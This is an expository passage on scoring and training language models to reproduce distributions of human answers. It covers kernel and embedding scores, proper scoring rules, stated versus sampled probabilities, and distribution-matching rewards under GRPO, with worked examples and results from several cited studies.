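A kernel score lets answers match partially. A language model first turns each answer into an *embedding*, a vector that represents its meaning, and the kernel k measures how similar two embeddings are, with 1 for identical ones. With two draws x₁ and x₂ and one reference y, the fair version of the score, written as a loss, is

½ + ½ k(x₁, x₂) − ½ [k(x₁, y) + k(x₂, y)].

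Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between two differently worded complaints about the same problem, 0.2 between a complaint about rents and one about crime, and 0.1 between random text and anything else, including other random text. Suppose also that people almost never choose the same words, and that random text gets the label "other". The table compares the kernel score with the two-draw Brier score computed on exact wording and on labels.

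| Model | Exact wording | Labels | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful sampler | about 1 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Always rents, in varied words | about 1 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Always the same sentence about rents | about 2 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Random text | about 1 | 2 | 0.45 |

Only the kernel score separates all four models. It penalises the third model more than the second because the third model, unlike the residents, doesn't vary its wording.

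Gruber and Buettner show how the expected kernel score splits up if developers train the same kind of model repeatedly, for example on different samples of data:

expected score = noise + bias + variance.

The noise depends only on how much people's answers vary. The bias is the squared distance between the true distribution and the average of the models' distributions. The variance measures how much the trained models' distributions differ from one another, not the spread of one model's draws. Averaging several models' distributions reduces the variance, but by less when the models make similar errors.

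The distinction matters for collapsed models. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, Gruber and Buettner cut the zeros in the training data to about 1% of their usual frequency, and the models largely failed to reproduce them. This failure increased only the bias. The variance kept falling during training because all the models failed in the same way. Agreement between separately trained models is therefore no evidence that they produce the right variety of answers.

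In their experiments with text, Gruber and Buettner test only one part of the kernel score, the average similarity between a model's own sampled answers. They call the negative of this average the *kernel entropy*, which is high when the answers differ in meaning. They gave OPT language models of several sizes about 26,000 questions from the CoQA and TriviaQA datasets, and used kernel entropy to predict which answers were correct. In almost all cases it predicted correctness better than the alternatives, which included semantic entropy and asking the model whether its answer was true. An answer counted as correct if it shared enough words, in the same order, with the reference answer.

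These results suggest that embeddings capture differences in meaning that matter for question answering. They don't show that the full kernel score ranks language models well, because the researchers didn't use it to judge the answers. The interpretation also depends on the task. In an experiment with generated speech, the relationship was reversed, so the examples with the least varied output had the worst scores.

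### When an embedding score is strictly proper

Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, explains which kernels can tell all distributions apart. A kernel represents each distribution by its average features. If different distributions always have different averages, the kernel is *characteristic*, and the kernel score is strictly proper. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but cosine similarity, the most common way to compare text embeddings, is not.

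Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings, and a kernel score based on it depends only on the average embedding of the answers. Suppose the embeddings are arrows of length 1 on a flat surface. Half of the residents' answers point 60 degrees to the left of north and half point 60 degrees to the right, so their average is an arrow of length 0.5 pointing north. A model whose answers point north 75% of the time and south 25% of the time has the same average. It therefore gets the same expected score of 0.375 as a faithful sampler, although it never gives an answer that a resident would give. A Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²), distinguishes the two, giving the faithful sampler 0.24 and the other model 0.53.

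This is the same weakness that makes squared error ignore spread when the evaluator scores only the mean. Cosine similarity may still be useful, and Gruber and Buettner found that it predicted correct answers about as well as the Gaussian kernel. But a good score based on it doesn't show that a model has the right distribution.

A characteristic kernel guarantees strict propriety only for distributions of embeddings. For the score to be strictly proper for text, different texts must have different embeddings. If the embedding model uses only the first 500 words, two essays that differ only after that point get the same vector and therefore the same score. Franca and Tong note that, for a broad family of distances, the distance between two distributions of features is never larger than the distance between the corresponding distributions of text. A small distance between features may therefore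 mean only that the features omit what the language model gets wrong.

A more common problem is that the embedding gives nearly identical vectors to sentences with different meanings. Suppose 70% of doctors write "The drug is safe for children" and 30% write "The drug is not safe for children", and the embedding model gives the two sentences a similarity of 0.98. A model that always writes the first sentence then scores only 0.0018 worse in expectation than the faithful sampler. With a kernel that treats the sentences as completely different, the gap would be 0.09, 50 times as large. The score is strictly proper in both cases, but with the first kernel the evaluator would need a very large number of questions to notice the error.

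Before ranking any models, an evaluator can check for this by reversing the key facts in human answers and seeing how much the score changes, or by repeating the evaluation with a different embedding model. In Franca and Tong's comparison, changing the model that computed the features moved one language model from second place to ninth, while changing the formula that compared the features made little difference.

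### Which distribution should the model match?

Baptista and colleagues give a general definition of the target. For each prompt, people's responses have some true distribution, and the model's responses have another. The evaluator measures the distance between the two distributions and averages it over the prompts that matter.

As with survey questions, one human response per prompt is enough to rank models with a proper score if there are many prompts. But an evaluator who wants to know how a model handles one particular prompt, such as a controversial question, needs many people's responses to it.

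The evaluator also has to decide whose responses to use as the target. Baptista and colleagues define the true distribution by all available text, which is a natural choice for a general language model but not for the town's survey. The survey's target should be the residents' answers, and a model that writes like a newspaper should score worse. Designing a training reward to match a distribution requires the same choice.

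Human text also contains mistakes. Suppose 20% of people name the same wrong city as a country's capital, and the rest answer correctly. Against their answers, a model that makes this mistake 20% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.32, while a model that always gives the right answer scores 0.40. The first model gets the better score because it simulates the population more accurately, although the second would be better for teaching geography.

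Ratings of quality also don't measure how closely a model's texts match human text. Franca and Tong asked language models to judge pairs of texts. One judge, Nemotron, gave the trained models ratings that had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings. It ranked CoBit-M third of the 12, although CoBit-M's texts as a collection were the furthest from real ones.

For mathematics problems, factual questions and most programming tasks, the evaluator should measure how often the answer is correct. When a question has a single correct answer, Baptista and colleagues suggest either scoring the model's distribution against that answer or comparing the answer with the output of greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. These methods can give different results, and the Brier score of a distribution also depends on how the mistakes are spread. If a model is right 60% of the time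 and otherwise always makes the same mistake, its Brier score is 0.32. If its mistakes are all different, the score is close to 0.16. In both cases, a user who asks once has a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer.

Translation, summarisation and practical advice usually allow many good answers, but how often people give each one seldom matters. A translator who always chooses the same excellent wording has done the job, even if other translators would have chosen differently, yet a proper score would penalise that consistency. Evaluators of these tasks should check the quality of each answer and, if users benefit from a choice, count how many different good answers the model can produce.

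## Should a model state its distribution or be sampled?

When the proportions of different answers matter, an evaluator can ask a language model to write down its probabilities, or ask it the question in many separate calls and count the answers. Written probabilities are easier to score, because a single reply is enough for any proper rule, including the logarithmic score. Repeated calls show what people get when they ask for an answer. The two methods often disagree so much that a good score on one is little evidence of a good score on the other.

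### How far the two disagree

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, where a traveller leaving Indianapolis would fly, with 300 airports to choose from. In 300 separate calls at a temperature of 0.2, it chose Chicago O'Hare every time. At a temperature of 1, it chose O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago Midway 3%. When they asked for probabilities instead, it spread them over about 35 airports, and the top five got only about half of the total.

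Huang and colleagues had no data on real travellers, so they couldn't check which method was closer to the truth. But the written distributions can't all be accurate, because they depended heavily on the model. Among three sizes of Llama, any two agreed on the most likely destination for only 5% to 30% of traveller profiles.

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, used ten large datasets about the US population as a reference. They asked open models questions such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. This gives the same result as sampling a very large number of answers at a temperature of 1 and counting the valid ones. They then asked the models to state the probability itself, in bands of five percentage points.

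A score of 100 means a model's distribution is statistically indistinguishable from the survey's, and 0 means it is no better than an uninformed guess, such as equal probabilities. On questions about one characteristic, such as age, the best average score was 22 for the answer probabilities and 41 for the stated ones. On questions that combined two to five characteristics, the best scores were 17 and 33. The stated probabilities were clearly better, but still not good. On a subset of the harder questions, a baseline that gave everyone the overall average scored 46.

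Part of the gap may come from the wording. Neither "name one destination" nor "has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" is a request for a random draw, so the most likely answer is a reasonable response. *Sample What You Say* removes this ambiguity by describing a distribution in the prompt and requesting one draw from it. Its main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, could name the distribution and its parameters at least 90% of the time for five of six common families. But when the prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

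Here the model's answers vary far too much, the opposite of the collapse in the airport example. For 27 distributions with few outcomes, the researchers ruled out sampling noise by calculating the model's probabilities exactly, and the median total variation distance from the target was still 0.37. Four larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, did no better on unfamiliar distributions. Choosing the best temperature separately for each target removed only 19% of the error there.

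A model can state a distribution by giving its parameters or by listing outcomes with their probabilities. The same small model could give the parameters, but most of its lists were unusable. The usable ones had a median distance of 0.71 from the target, which was no better than the model's own draws. Other researchers have had more success with lists from larger models.

### Why rewarding single answers narrows them

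*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is a common reinforcement learning method for training language models. For each prompt, the model produces a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

If the reward in the survey example is exact-match accuracy, the answer 20 has a higher average reward than 80, so training makes 20 more likely until the model stops giving 80. When answers are rewarded one at a time, a mixture never has a higher average reward than the best single answer, and the same is true of scores that use a single draw.

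Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, show how this can affect a property that isn't part of the reward. They first taught Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve mathematics problems in five languages in roughly equal proportions, then rewarded it only for correct answers. The model concentrated on Chinese after training on grade-school problems and on Spanish after training on competition problems. In a similar experiment with five programming languages, it largely went back to Python.

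If every answer in a group gets the same score, based on how well the group matches the target distribution, the model learns nothing under GRPO, because subtracting the group average leaves every answer with zero. *Sample What You Say* instead divides 256 answers into four subgroups and compares their scores. On most of the training distributions, the typical error was still the same at the end of training as at the start. All 64 answers in a subgroup share one score, so the signal doesn't identify which of them were too common or too rare.

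### Giving each answer its own credit

The paper's solution is the *witness advantage*. If the target gives answer x probability q(x), each answer x in the group gets the reward

2 × (q(x) − share of the other answers in the group that are also x).

Suppose the model produces nine 20s and one 80, and the target is 70% 20s and 30% 80s. None of the other nine answers is 80, so the 80 gets a reward of 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. For each 20, eight of the other nine answers are also 20, so it gets 2 × (0.7 − 8/9) ≈ −0.38. Training therefore makes 80 more likely. Before GRPO subtracts the average reward, the expected update is gradient descent on the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the target's, which is the divergence of the Brier score.

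This reward requires a known target. If each question has only one respondent, a developer can replace q(x) with 1 when the model's answer matches the respondent's and 0 when it doesn't, because this number averages to q(x). *this-that-model-1.0* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) uses a reward of this kind to train a small decision model. Taken over the whole group, the reward extends the two-draw formula behind BrierLM to more than two draws.

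Kulkarni and colleagues derive rewards for four measures of distance between distributions. In the table, q is the target probability of an answer and p is its share of the group. The examples use a group of 16 answers, fifteen 20s and one 80.

| Distance | Reward for an answer | The one 80 | Each 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (L2) | q − p | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Forward Kullback-Leibler | q/p − 1 | 3.80 | −0.25 |
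| Reverse Kullback-Leibler | ln q − ln p | 1.57 | −0.29 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ ln((p + q)/2p) | 0.53 | −0.07 |

The logarithmic score corresponds to the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence. The reverse divergence swaps the roles of model and target, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average. Rewards based on these three divergences and on squared distance all favour the missing answer, but squared distance gives a rare answer much less extra credit than the forward divergence does.

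### What small groups distort

These rewards are correct if p is the model's true probability. A share counted from a small group introduces several errors.

First, the share used to score an answer includes that answer. Suppose the model already produces 80 the correct 30% of the time. In a group of 16 that contains a particular 80, the average share of 80s is (1 + 15 × 0.3)/16, or 34%. The squared-distance reward therefore averages −0.044 for 80 and −0.019 for 20, so training pushes an already correct model towards 20. The witness advantage avoids this by leaving out the answer it is scoring. For the forward Kullback-Leibler reward, including the answer has almost no effect, because the average reward for 80 is only −0.7¹⁶, or −0.003.

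Subtracting the group average causes a second error, even with the witness advantage. Each 80 lowers the rewards of the other 80s in its group, which lowers the average subtracted from its own reward. Common answers benefit from this more than rare ones. In the survey example, the formulas in *Sample What You Say* imply that with groups of two, the model does best if it never answers 80. Two draws are therefore too few to train a distribution with ordinary GRPO, although they are enough to score one fairly. The best share of 80s is 10% with groups of three, 20% with groups of four and 29.7% with groups of 64. The same shares give the best plug-in CRPS with one draw fewer.

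The third problem is that no reward can encourage an answer that is absent from the group. Some models that Kulkarni and colleagues trained produced a wanted category less than 2% of the time. When all the answers in a group belong to the same category, they get the same distributional reward, which cancels out.

### Results on new distributions

*Sample What You Say* measures error as the total variation distance minus the distance expected from a perfect sampler with the same number of draws, so a perfect sampler averages 0. The table compares the witness advantage with supervised training on the target probabilities, which uses the logarithmic score as its loss. The first two rows leave out one family with many rare outcomes.

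| Distributions tested | Untrained | Witness advantage | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Same families, new parameters | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| New families | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Supervised training fitted familiar distributions better, but it lowered the model's score by 10 points on a test of general knowledge and by 23 on a test of following instructions. The witness advantage left both scores almost unchanged. The comparison is somewhat unfair to supervised training, because the researchers didn't tune it to preserve other abilities and used a learning rate five times as high.

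Results for new families varied widely around the average. Error fell from 0.61 to 0.14 for the logarithmic series, which resembles one of the training families, but didn't improve for the number of empty boxes when balls are dropped at random. In another test, training on a single distribution reduced the average error by about a third. But that model had mostly learned one shape and did badly when the parameter changed.

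Results were better for survey questions with at most six options. Training on opinion questions and on draws from urns of coloured balls reduced the error on new opinion questions from 0.26 to 0.03. It also reduced the error from 0.48 to 0.15 on a task not used in training, about the book preferences of different demographic groups. These prompts stated the right proportions, so they tested whether the model could follow a distribution, not whether it knew one. When the researchers removed the proportions from the prompts for the two training tasks, the error still fell from 0.31 to 0.11.

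Rewarding diversity without rewarding the right proportions made sampling worse than no training. The researchers rewarded the model for entropy and for valid answers, but gave it no information about how well its proportions matched the target. Its error rose from 0.48 to 0.66 on the training distributions and to 0.73 on new parameters. Many of these targets, such as the coin that almost always lands tails, need less randomness. A benchmark that rewards variety for its own sake would have the same fault.

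Kulkarni and colleagues found that no single distance was best. In a simple task where the model chose one of five correct answers, the forward Kullback-Leibler reward gave the closest match on new topics. When they also rewarded correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems, the reverse Kullback-Leibler reward was best in five of six comparisons. The squared distance was usually the worst. In the hardest programming test, the target excluded Python and C++, the model's strongest languages. The remaining Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.095 with the squared distance and 0.006 with the reverse Kullback-Leibler reward.

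The self-count probably doesn't explain this, because both targets gave equal shares to all permitted categories, and with equal shares the bias doesn't change which distribution scores best. The weak correction for rare categories is a more likely reason. Matching the target also lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone.

Their measure for the mathematics and programming tests has the same weakness as a population histogram. It pools 800 answers to 200 problems, so a model could get a perfect score even if it always used Hindi for one problem and French for another.

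### Five proper rules, five different forecasters

Rewarding one answer at a time stops being a problem when each answer is a probability forecast. A proper rule can then score each answer separately, and any variation between answers to the same question is noise.

Turtel and colleagues used this approach to train OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events. They trained five versions, each with a different strictly proper rule, and tested them on 965 other questions. Besides the logarithmic and Brier scores, they used the *spherical score*, which divides the probability of the outcome by the length of the vector of probabilities, and two *beta scores*. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to decision thresholds at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to thresholds near one half.

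| Rule used in training | Logarithmic score | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

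Calibration error is the average gap between forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. The ranking column gives the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast probability than one that did not happen.

All five rules have the same best forecast, but the trained models made different kinds of errors. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of each improvement came from less bias, more information about the outcome and less random noise. The version trained on the Brier score gained the most information, while the one trained on the logarithmic score had the least noise. The spherical and Beta(8,8) versions were noisier than the untrained model.

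Beta(8,8) was the weakest on most measures, perhaps because only 28.5% of the test events happened and it hardly distinguishes between low probabilities. At a threshold of 10%, its weight is about 1/400 of the Brier score's.

The comparison is limited because most of the rules had a single training run and the models' average reply length ranged from about 360 to 2,700 tokens. When the researchers repeated the logarithmic and Brier versions with three random seeds, small differences in overall scores were unstable, but the contrast between information and noise remained.

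A training method can undo the incentives of even a strictly proper reward. The original GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues left out the division to preserve the scoring rule's incentives. Suppose the true probability is 30% and a group contains two forecasts, 20% and 40%. After the division, whichever forecast scores better always gets the same positive reward and the other gets the same negative reward, regardless of which proper rule is used. The event fails to happen 70% of the time, so the lower forecast usually gets the positive reward, and training would push the model towards 0%.

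These results mean that propriety alone is not enough reason to choose a score for a benchmark. The logarithmic and Brier versions each did best on the score used to train them, so the choice of score can decide which model ranks first when their performance is similar. The evaluator should choose the score based on the decisions that depend on the forecasts, for example the logarithmic score if people will act on small probabilities. It also matters whether people will read one forecast or the average of several. Averaging removes noise, so it would help the Brier version more and hide the main strength of the logarithmic one.

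### Which distribution should a benchmark score?

The main objection to scoring stated probabilities, which the evidence supports, is that they may not determine what the model does. For example, Llama-3.3-70B chooses Chicago for every traveller, and a benchmark that scored its written distribution of airports would not detect this.

Repeated sampling is expensive and noisy. Plečko and colleagues decided against it for closed models because 100 draws per question would have multiplied their costs by at least 100. Even with 100 draws, an estimate near 50% would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

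Measuring one probability takes that many draws, but ranking models over many questions does not. In the survey example, the two-draw fair CRPS needs about 206 calls to separate the faithful sampler from the constant 20, compared with 37 if the model could state its distribution exactly. Sampling therefore takes between five and six times as many calls here, which would be practical for many benchmarks.

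Stated probabilities are also noisy. When Huang and colleagues repeated a request for a written distribution, the five airports rated most likely often changed slightly. Scoring one reply per question measures what a user who gets only one reply would see, but the evaluator needs enough questions to average out the variation.

The choice should depend on how people will use the model. If a program or a person reads the probabilities, as in forecasting, the benchmark should score the stated distribution. If users receive single answers, the benchmark should score samples generated with the same prompt and temperature that the product uses.

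A developer who needs simulated respondents can sometimes combine the two methods by asking the model for probabilities and having ordinary software sample from them. The stated distribution then determines the behaviour, so the objection no longer applies. This works for a question with a few options, but it is much harder for a long interview, where each answer should fit the earlier ones, or for free text, where nobody can list all the possible answers.

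Where the budget allows, scoring both the stated and the sampled distributions on the same questions helps locate the fault. A model that states the right proportions but samples badly may need only different training or an external source of randomness. If its stated proportions are also wrong, better sampling would reproduce the wrong distribution more faithfully.
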